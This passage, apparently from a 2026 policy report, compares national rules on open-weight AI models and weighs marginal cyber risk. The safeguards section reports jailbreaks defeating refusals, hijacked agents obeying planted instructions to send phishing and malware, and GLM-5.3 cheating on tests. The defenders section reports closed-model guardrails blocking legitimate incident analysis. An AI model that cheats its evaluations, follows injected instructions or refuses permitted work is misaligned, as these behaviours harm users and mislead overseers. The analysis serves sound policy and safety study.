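Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not issued a final list by early December 2026. The commerce ministry proposed an earlier revision of the same catalogue on 2 January 2025 and, after consultation, went ahead with controls on gallium extraction and battery cathode technology, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports. That process took a little over six months, until mid-July. At the same speed, the AI list would take effect around the end of April 2027, and developers would have to register listed open releases until then.

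## Open models in other countries' rules

China can block the export of a restricted model, and the United States can cut off the model's developer from chips. Most other governments can do neither, because foreign companies trained the models their citizens use. Their rules mainly determine who is responsible when a local company deploys one of these models. Several of these governments also see open weights as a way to depend less on foreign companies.

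| Country | Main text | Status | Treatment of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | No apparent exemption; safety duties start at 10^26 FLOP |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since 1 March 2026 | No exemption; incentives for companies that share models |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, pending in the Chamber of Deputies | Open-source clause, without legal force |
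| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | Government planned to leave published models outside the main duties |
| United Kingdom, Japan, India | Principles, a promotion act and guidelines | No binding safety duties on model developers | No separate rule |

### South Korea

South Korea enacted its AI law in January 2025, and the law and its enforcement decree took effect a year later (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The law covers "high-impact" AI, "high-performance" AI and the transparency of generative AI. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes South Korea as the first country to set safety requirements for the most powerful systems, but the EU's equivalent duties had already applied for more than five months when the Korean law took effect.

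In South Korea, high-performance AI means systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. Under the draft decree described in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, a system qualifies only if it also meets criteria that the science minister sets. Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) reported that the government planned to finalise that draft largely unchanged.

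The Korean test is narrower than the European one because the minister's criteria can exclude systems above 10^26 FLOP but can't add any below it, whereas the European Commission can designate a model that falls below its threshold. The Asia Business Daily reported that when the ministry explained the draft in September 2025, it said no model in the world had reached 10^26 FLOP, though it expected some to do so soon. Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably below that level too.

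Publishing a model's weights does not appear to exempt it from South Korea's AI law, whose general exclusion covers AI used solely for national defence or security. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that individuals, organisations and national institutions can all be "AI developers", so universities are not automatically exempt either. A hobbyist could still argue that uploading a free model is not the kind of AI business the law regulates.

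The EU exempts developers of qualifying open models from appointing a local representative, whereas South Korea bases the requirement on the size of the business. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* lists the thresholds in the draft decree for a provider without a Korean office: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million), annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $7.5 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea over three months. A foreign company that gives its weights away but earns 10 billion won a year from hosting would need a representative. The user threshold would be harder to apply to people who run their own copies of a model.

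The rules on high-impact AI are likely to affect more users of open models. The Act's definitions, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), cover systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, drinking water, hiring, lending and the assessment of pupils. These definitions don't depend on compute. If a Korean lender fine-tunes a small Qwen model to assess loan applications, it may have to provide human oversight, draw up a plan to protect users and keep records of its safety measures. It must also try to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system. A very large model used in the same way could be subject to both these duties and the compute-based ones, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

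Yoo reported that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised not to impose fines for a time. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so a large developer has more reason to worry about its reputation and its relations with the ministry than about the fine.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's AI law has no compute threshold and no exemption for open models. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the government's news portal, translates the full text. Article 25(5) entitles companies that share data, models, tools or research results to incentives or support, though the government still has to specify the incentives in regulations. Article 18(1) promotes open source code to strengthen "technological autonomy, safety, and national sovereignty". The law does not define "open source" or specify whether sharing a model requires more than publishing its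 weights.

Another provision may help open models more, although it does not mention them. Article 16(5) requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on Vietnam's national AI infrastructure if the prime minister lists them. A Vietnamese hospital network could install an open-weight model on that infrastructure, but it could use a closed American model only if the developer agreed to place its private weights there.

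The duties fit published weights less well. Article 3 counts anyone who fine-tunes all or part of a model as a developer if they directly control the method, the training data or the parameters. There is no equivalent of the EU's one-third test, so a student who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a small model could count as a developer. After a serious incident, developers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. An open-weight developer cannot recall other people's copies, but Article 12(5) lets the government adjust these responsibilities to the severity and scope of the incident. The government could use that power to set a more realistic duty for open models.

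In Vietnam, if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it (the deployer) must compensate the victim and may then ask the provider or developer for reimbursement, "subject to any agreement between the parties". Licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 disclaim most liability. An open-model developer could argue that the licence is such an agreement, which would leave the deployer to bear the cost. Deployers of systems that were already operating in March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance.

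### Brazil and Canada

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 contains an open-source clause, but developers cannot rely on it. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, days after a committee approved the text analysed in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024). The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. A year later, civil society groups were still asking the deputy in charge, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to publish his revised text and allow time to study it, according to Transparência Brasil's *Urgency of transparency and greater participation of civil society* (2025).

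The government complicated the timetable in December 2025 by proposing a second bill to create the regulatory system. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains that only the executive can propose some of these administrative structures, so Congress has to combine the two bills. If the deputies make significant changes, the Senate must vote again. Congress's advisory council on communications, the Conselho de Comunicação Social (2026), held a public hearing on the bill, and slides on the Senado Federal's website describe the bill as "parked" in a Chamber committee. The open-source clause could therefore still change or be removed. It would also help if the deputies specified whether the clause covers models as well as finished systems, a distinction that Canada's government had trouble maintaining.

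Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill. In March 2023 the government published a companion document explaining how the act would work. According to the summary in Fasken's *A Roadmap for AI Regulation in Canada* (2023), a researcher who publishes a model as open source is not "making available for use" under the document, because the model is not a complete AI system. BLG (2023) also concluded that the act would apply to fully fledged systems, not to models or open-source tools for building them. The companion document added that the act would cover anyone who offered a complete high-impact system, even if they gave open access to it.

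Canada's approach would have made a developer's responsibility depend on what it released. Someone who uploaded weights would have had no duties under it, while a company that turned those weights into a hiring tool would have had to comply. This was simpler than the EU's licence test and would have protected hobbyists well. But it would also have let a developer publish a very dangerous model without assessing it, as long as someone else turned the model into a finished system.

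The government moved away from this position in late 2023, when it proposed amendments that would regulate machine-learning models directly. Sookman's *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* (2023) objected that the act would now "ensnare whole ecosystems of AI model developers", including researchers and open-source developers, and contrasted this with the EU's approach. That overstated the difference, because the EU's AI Act also places duties on model developers. However, the EU limits those duties to general-purpose models, while the Canadian amendments referred to machine-learning models more broadly. Cohere, a Canadian language-model developer, asked Parliament to narrow the wording to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which would have exempted most open models while still covering the most powerful ones.

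Parliament never settled the question because the bill lapsed when the session ended in January 2025. Canada's more recent policy relies on support. Its 2026 AI strategy emphasises international collaboration. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told The Logic that this was a good way to make progress with open source.

### The United Kingdom, Japan and India

None of these three governments requires a developer to test a model or obtain a licence before publishing its weights. The UK's white paper of March 2023 asked existing regulators to apply five general principles in their own fields. The UK's AI Security Institute measures what open-weight models can do, but it has no power to stop a developer from releasing one. The country also gives computing power to developers of open-source AI tools, according to The Logic.

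Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and issue guidance, but the act includes no fines. It does not distinguish between open and closed models. A Japanese company that publishes weights therefore has to consider general laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, more than any AI-specific duty.

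India came closest to restricting releases. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory that told online platforms and other intermediaries to get the government's explicit permission before making untested or unreliable AI models available to users in India. They also had to label the output as possibly unreliable. Read literally, the advisory could have required a website to seek permission before hosting an experimental open-weight model, and most new open models are experimental in some sense.

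Start-ups and investors protested. The minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups, although its text did not make this clear. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 continue in this direction, relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

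### Open weights as a route to national control

Countries that cannot train leading models have their own reason to oppose restrictions on open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes this case in detail. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, but the paper presents his own position. Few countries have the chips, energy and specialists to train the most advanced systems. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and that 30 of those countries offered graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The United States and China together had 49 of the GPU-equipped regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

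A government without advanced AI chips can send its data to a foreign company's model or run a weaker model at home. Open weights improve the second option, because officials can download a small model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages and laws. Gomes argues that restricting these models would push people towards foreign clouds, unofficial tools and suppliers that local authorities cannot supervise.

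His evidence for this last step is indirect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff used prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade chip controls and workplace bans on AI, but they leave open how many people would obtain restricted weights and whether a government would risk running a public service on an illegal copy.

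Gomes argues that running a model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train one, and that cheap access to foreign services still leaves it dependent on their owners. He is responding to the possibility that the gap in computing power might close by itself as costs fall. He reports that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. His point about training also applies to open weights, since downloading a model does not teach anyone how to build its successor.

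In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and customers outside the United States lost them overnight, which showed why they might want local copies. A Lawfare article describes three announcements that followed and interprets them all as responses to American policy. The day after the restriction, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence and advertised that any company could run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering advanced capability "without the risk of export controls". American policy plausibly influenced the timing and marketing of these announcements, although Rio must have started work on its model well before the directive.

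### Dependence on Chinese releases

Rio's model also shows a weakness in the sovereignty argument, since the city depends on a Chinese company for the base model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". It calls for Europe to develop alternatives to both Chinese open-weight models and closed American ones.

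A September article in Lawfare compares open weights with the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies supplied for telephone and broadband networks. After Ethiopia accepted such equipment, it needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining position. The article argues that free weights serve the same purpose, because a country that adopts them also needs the chips, cloud services and software to run them. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, likewise lists worldwide adoption of Chinese cloud infrastructure among five reasons for China's open releases.

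The comparison with telephone networks is only partly convincing. Replacing a national network means replacing equipment across the country, while a company can often switch to another open model by repeating its fine-tuning and tests. It can also run Chinese weights on American chips. The comparison would be stronger if the best Chinese models ran well only on Chinese hardware. Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open models already give China's chipmakers something to optimise their products for.

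Continued access to China's open models is a more immediate problem. Cheung and Wang's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS in October 2026, treats China's draft export controls as a sign that its long-standing support for open-weight models may be changing. Cheung and Wang expect China to release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones for security and keep the most sensitive at home. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) offers a calmer interpretation of the October draft, arguing that Beijing is leaving the supply open while making clear that it could close it. The article adds that a cut-off could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own industry.

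After such a cut-off, Rio could keep using its existing copy, but the city would have to fix newly discovered flaws itself or find someone else to do it. This may be acceptable for a service that translates official letters, but it is a much greater weakness in cyber defence, where defenders may have to use an old model against attackers who use new ones.

Hardware limits a country's independence wherever a model's weights come from. Benamar, writing on the internet-policy site CircleID in August 2026, describes the cost of GPUs, electricity and cloud platforms as a barrier even for countries that use open models. At one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 38 such chips just to hold its weights. A ministry that cannot buy them has to rent them, often from a foreign cloud company, and loses some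 of the control it wanted from an open model.

Governments can reduce these dependencies without training a leading model themselves. They can keep tested copies of models from several countries, own enough hardware for essential services and pay local teams to maintain the models they use. More suppliers would help too, which is one reason Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. For now, a country that wants the most capable open weights has to choose mainly among Chinese models.

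## Does publishing weights add enough danger to need its own rules?

Criminals can misuse open-weight models, but they can also misuse closed models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools. The case for special rules therefore depends on marginal risk, the extra danger from publishing weights beyond what existing tools already pose. If a model only helps people do what other tools already allow, a rule against publishing it would burden researchers and companies and prevent very little harm.

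The danger that publishing weights adds, known as marginal risk, depends on safeguards as well as ability. Closed models are usually more capable than open ones, but their developers can refuse requests and close accounts. An open-weight model several months behind the best may therefore still be the most capable one that a criminal can use without anyone watching.

The baseline for measuring added danger also changes as new models are released. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned a version to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard keeps changing and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model adds little danger compared with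 the last release, even though a year of such releases adds a great deal.

Governments have made different assumptions about how large the risk is. The American review framework, as press reports describe it, leaves out open models, which implies either that publishing weights adds little danger or that a review could not reduce it. The Biden administration exempted open weights from its export rule partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. California and New York apply the same safety duties to open and closed models. The EU exempts most open models from paperwork, but its code of practice treats the ease of removing safeguards as a source of risk. China's draft export controls depend more on what a technology can do.

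### How far behind open models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones requiring a decade of security experience. It also had the models attack simulated company networks. Taking over the one it describes in detail requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

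Epoch AI combines results from many cybersecurity tests into a single index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. The best closed models had reached 171. Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

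In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro as part of a general comparison. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, with two of the benchmarks not public.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
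| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months in October |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| CAISI, general tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |

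The estimates differ partly because they are based on different dates. AISI counted from the release of one model to the release of the other, while Epoch AI counted back from October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out. If Epoch AI had counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the same scores would have given a gap of four or five months, close to AISI's figure for short tasks. Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro differ for the same reason. A gap measured up to the present grows every day until someone publishes a better open model.

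The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind closed models, whereas CAISI's put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, because the questions circulate online. Private tests are harder to prepare for, but also harder for outsiders to check.

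The open model GLM-5.2 was closer to the best models in hacking than in general ability. CAISI (2026) found that its general ability matched that of a closed model from December 2025, but its cyber ability matched that of one from February 2026. Open models are therefore not always weaker at hacking than at other things, although comparing Raschka's three months with Epoch AI's six or seven might suggest that they are.

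Raschka also excludes closed models that the public cannot use. This is the right comparison for judging what criminals can already get, but it understates how long dangerous abilities exist before they become freely available. Anthropic, for example, first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

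AISI calls this interval preparation time. In July it estimated the interval at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of the open models released in 2025. AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap had broadly held while open models had become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. A lag this steady gives governments time to prepare tests, but it does not justify exempting open models from them.

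A model can add danger by being cheaper to use, even if it is no more capable than existing ones. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on AISI's 32-step network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but someone willing to fail often could try it on about seventy targets for the price of one attempt with Opus.

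### How well the safeguards hold

Most published tests of safeguards use "jailbreaks", requests worded to get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American reference models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

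CAISI published these results with a statement by the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates", so they also served to promote American AI. Because the American models evaluated included the open-weight gpt-oss, the results do not separate open models from closed ones. At least part of the difference probably comes from how much work each developer puts into safeguards.

Later tests of Chinese models also found weak protection. In *Security Stress Test*, a 2026 study by the research organisation FAR.AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but attackers with little skill got past its refusals 98% to 100% of the time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given by the non-profit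 SaferAI. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish its safety work. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic then found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the comparison, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

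These studies matter for companies that build products on open models and for people who use the models through a hosted service. They are less informative about private copies. CAISI warns that users can get around the safeguards on those copies, no matter how robust the safeguards are. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release, even though OpenAI had delayed the release for extra safety testing.

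Developers are looking for protections that last longer, such as models that resist tampering or that have "unlearned" dangerous knowledge. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found some of these methods easy to get around and others damaging to useful abilities, but think it is too early to dismiss them. For now, a government should assume that a determined user can use the full abilities of any published model. This is a reason to test models without their safeguards, as the EU's code in effect requires.

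### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning the dangerous skill. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%.

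The removal worked, but it offset only about a sixth of the new model's gain. Maier (2026) suggests a possible reason in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. He infers that Moonshot built the model on the same base as Kimi K3 and changed mainly the later stages of training. If so, Moonshot could filter the new material but not what the base model had already learned. General programming skill probably matters too, because finding flaws in software takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. AISI's December result, from a different kind of test, fits this explanation. Even after the filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's networks.

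Filtering still has an advantage over refusals, because teaching a model an ability it lacks should take more data and expertise than unlocking one it has been trained to refuse to use. Filtering may work better for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen, than for hacking, where the dangerous skill is hard to separate from a useful one. Moonshot's figures come from one company and one test, so they can't settle this, and they don't show how much of the missing 9.5 points further training could restore. Filtering also removes these abilities for defenders, which is a drawback if they rely on open models.

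### The benefit to defenders

In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model to analyze a break-in to its systems by OpenAI models, after the guardrails of closed models blocked that analysis. Uren explains that the closed models' developers could not tell whether they were helping the victim or an attacker.

The open model, GLM 5.2, reconstructed the sequence of events, identified which passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. It was useful partly because it lacked the restrictions that CAISI and SaferAI worried were missing. A rule that forced Z.ai to make the model's refusals stricter and impossible to remove might have left Hugging Face without this help.

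The example is strong evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate work, but weaker evidence that defenders need the most capable models to be open. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and the account of how well GLM 5.2 performed comes from the company itself. Closed developers could also approve security teams in advance and relax the restrictions for them. That would help a large company with a security department more than a small one that starts looking for such a programme only after an attack, and the victim would still have to send its data to an outside company.

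The attack itself supports the other side of the argument. OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of similar intrusions soon.

### Whether more ability has meant more harm

A real attack requires more than benchmarks measure. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and nothing penalised a model for setting off an alarm. Cheating may also inflate scores. AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in tests by the security company Irregular. On the other hand, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune them for its tests.

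Some experiments come closer to real conditions. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the period between when a fix for the Firefox browser is published and when users receive it. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build working attacks on six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This shows that a downloadable model can threaten software with 200 million users. But an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website before they received the update, and then profit from what the attack stole.

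Nathan Lambert, who has worked on Ai2's open Olmo models, argues that such obstacles have kept the harm small. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he recalls warnings in April that criminals with Claude Mythos Preview would cause a disaster. He thinks GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level, and more than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165, so its release tested the April warnings a little less fully than he suggests.

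Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suggests why harm might lag behind what models can do. As of September, he had seen no increase in attacks using previously unknown flaws. Criminals who can still break in through years-old flaws have little need for a model that discovers new ones. This is reassuring for now, but less so once defenders fix the old flaws.

In October, a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, which some people called "Black October", made Lambert nervous about his view. He largely kept to it but admitted that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive period of repairs he expected. The disclosures do not prove him wrong, because a rise in disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are finding them first. The disclosures also do not show whether anyone used an open model to find the flaws.

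In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues warned against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. They are right about rare disasters, because many months can pass without one even when there is a small chance of a very bad one. Taken too far, though, this precautionary argument would justify restricting any technology regardless of its record. Everyday cybercrime involves frequent attacks, so a long period without a change in them should count as some evidence of safety.

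The evidence is strong enough to justify testing the most capable open models, with their safeguards removed, before release. Testing takes a developer some weeks, and a mistaken release cannot be undone. The evidence does not justify banning open models in general, or placing heavier duties on the thousands of smaller ones that add nothing to what attackers already have. Nearly all of the measurements concern hacking, however, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. The case for caution may be stronger in biology, because human bodies can't be updated like software, but much less of the evidence there compares open and closed models.

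Opponents of special rules should change their minds if investigators trace a series of serious attacks to people who ran open-weight models and could not have carried out the attacks without them. Such evidence will be hard to collect, so a controlled study could help sooner. The study would compare novices using an open model without safeguards to novices using a search engine and ordinary access to closed models. If the first group did much better at a dangerous task, the difference would directly measure marginal risk.

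Supporters of special rules should relax them if models as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro circulate for a year or more without a rise in successful attacks by unskilled criminals, after allowing for better defences. They should also reconsider if independent researchers try and fail to teach a filtered model the missing skills, or if criminals get the same help from closed models despite the safeguards. In the last case, publishing weights would add little danger, and closed models would be the more urgent problem for governments.

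## Which models should be regulated: thresholds compared on the same releases

To require tests only for the most capable open models, regulators must be able to identify those models, preferably before anyone can download them. The EU, California, New York and South Korea use training compute. California and New York also use the developer's revenue to decide how much it must do. The US federal review relies on measured hacking ability. China's 2023 rules apply to anyone who offers a service to the public, and several American proposals depend on whether the developer is Chinese.

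The compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. South Korea uses a threshold of at least 10^26, which The Asia Business Daily says reflects a US national security memorandum. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft safety notice that combines this threshold with a second test.

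### Four releases under six sets of rules

The differences are easier to see when the same releases go through every set of rules. The four below are invented:

- **University model:** a university publishes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained with 7 × 10^23 FLOP, under Apache 2.0.
- **American model:** an American company with revenue above $500 million publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
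- **Chinese model:** a Chinese company publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP under the MIT licence.
- **Start-up's chatbot:** a start-up fine-tunes the Chinese model with 10^21 FLOP, keeps the new weights private and sells access to a chatbot in Europe and California.

All four models produce only text, so California's labelling law does not apply. "Inferred" marks results that depend on an interpretation no court or authority has confirmed. The other results follow from the figures in the rules or, for the federal review, from press reports.

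| Rules | University model | American model | Chinese model | Start-up's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Copyright policy and training summary, or nothing if the release is non-commercial research (inferred) | All general duties and the safety duties | All general duties and the safety duties | No duties for the model (inferred); must tell users they are talking to a machine |
| US federal | None | None; the voluntary review leaves out open models | None for the release | None; probably too weak for the voluntary review (inferred) |
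| California, SB 53 | None | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | None | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | None | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement and a fee | None | None |
| China | None (inferred) | None for the weights (inferred) | Registration before release if the technology is on the draft export list (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| South Korea | No safety duties | Safety duties if it also meets the minister's criteria (inferred) | No safety duties | No safety duties |

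The Chinese model was trained with five times the compute of the EU's threshold but half that of the American and Korean one. The EU therefore requires its developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, while California, New York and South Korea do not require the developer to do anything about the model's safety. Llama 3.1 405B and probably Kimi K3.1 Pro also fall between the two thresholds.

The American model is above every compute threshold, but the federal review leaves it out because its weights are public. If the company kept the weights private, officials could ask to see the model before release, provided it was good enough at hacking. California's duties are the same whether or not the weights are public. California wants large developers to explain publicly how they handle catastrophic risks, whereas the federal review is meant to give defenders a head start.

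The same company would have additional obligations in New York. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement every two years, naming its main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Weights that anyone in New York can download probably meet that condition. California's law has no such limit, so Morrison Foerster thinks it may reach developers outside California.

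The university's position in the EU depends more on why it releases the model than on compute. The model exceeds the 10^23 FLOP that indicates a general-purpose model, but models above that figure are not always general-purpose. The European Commission gives the example of one trained with 10^24 FLOP that only plays chess. The university's language model is probably general-purpose. However, the Commission changed the figure it first proposed after finding that several of its example models below 10^23 FLOP came from academics and non-profits. They had trained the models only for research, and the Commission considered these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This supports treating a purely academic release as outside the Act, although a university that used the model to win commercial contracts would have a weaker argument.

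The start-up has the fewest duties for its model, even though it could have removed the model's refusals. Its fine-tuning used about 1/17,000 of the compute that, under the EU's one-third test, would indicate it had become the provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, so most modifiers would also fall below the one-third threshold. The Chinese company remains responsible for the model in Europe because the MIT licence does not exclude the EU.

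### Why governments use training compute

A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists early measurement among the key advantages of training compute. It adds that third parties such as cloud companies may be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that models needing a lot of compute usually come from well-funded developers.

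Compute is also related to ability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models showing that models trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. The relationship is much weaker for individual tasks. A regulator can use compute to find models that are likely to be among the best overall, but not to tell whether a particular model would help someone break into a power station.

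The estimates are accurate enough for most cases. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the formula and a calculation based on the hardware can differ by a factor of two. An error of that size would not move the university model across any of the higher thresholds, but it could raise the estimate for the Chinese model to 10^26 FLOP, which is South Korea's threshold.

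The California Legislature has told the state's Department of Technology that, when it reviews the law's definitions, it should look for a simple test that outsiders can verify and that ideally lets developers know before training whether the law will cover them. A compute threshold is simple, and developers can usually tell before training whether they will cross it. It is harder for outsiders to verify, even for open-weight models, because they may not know how many tokens the developer trained on.

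### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

The best-known objection is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In early 2025 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown this at the frontier (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*). By the calculation given earlier, DeepSeek-V3's training compute was only a third of the EU's threshold. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

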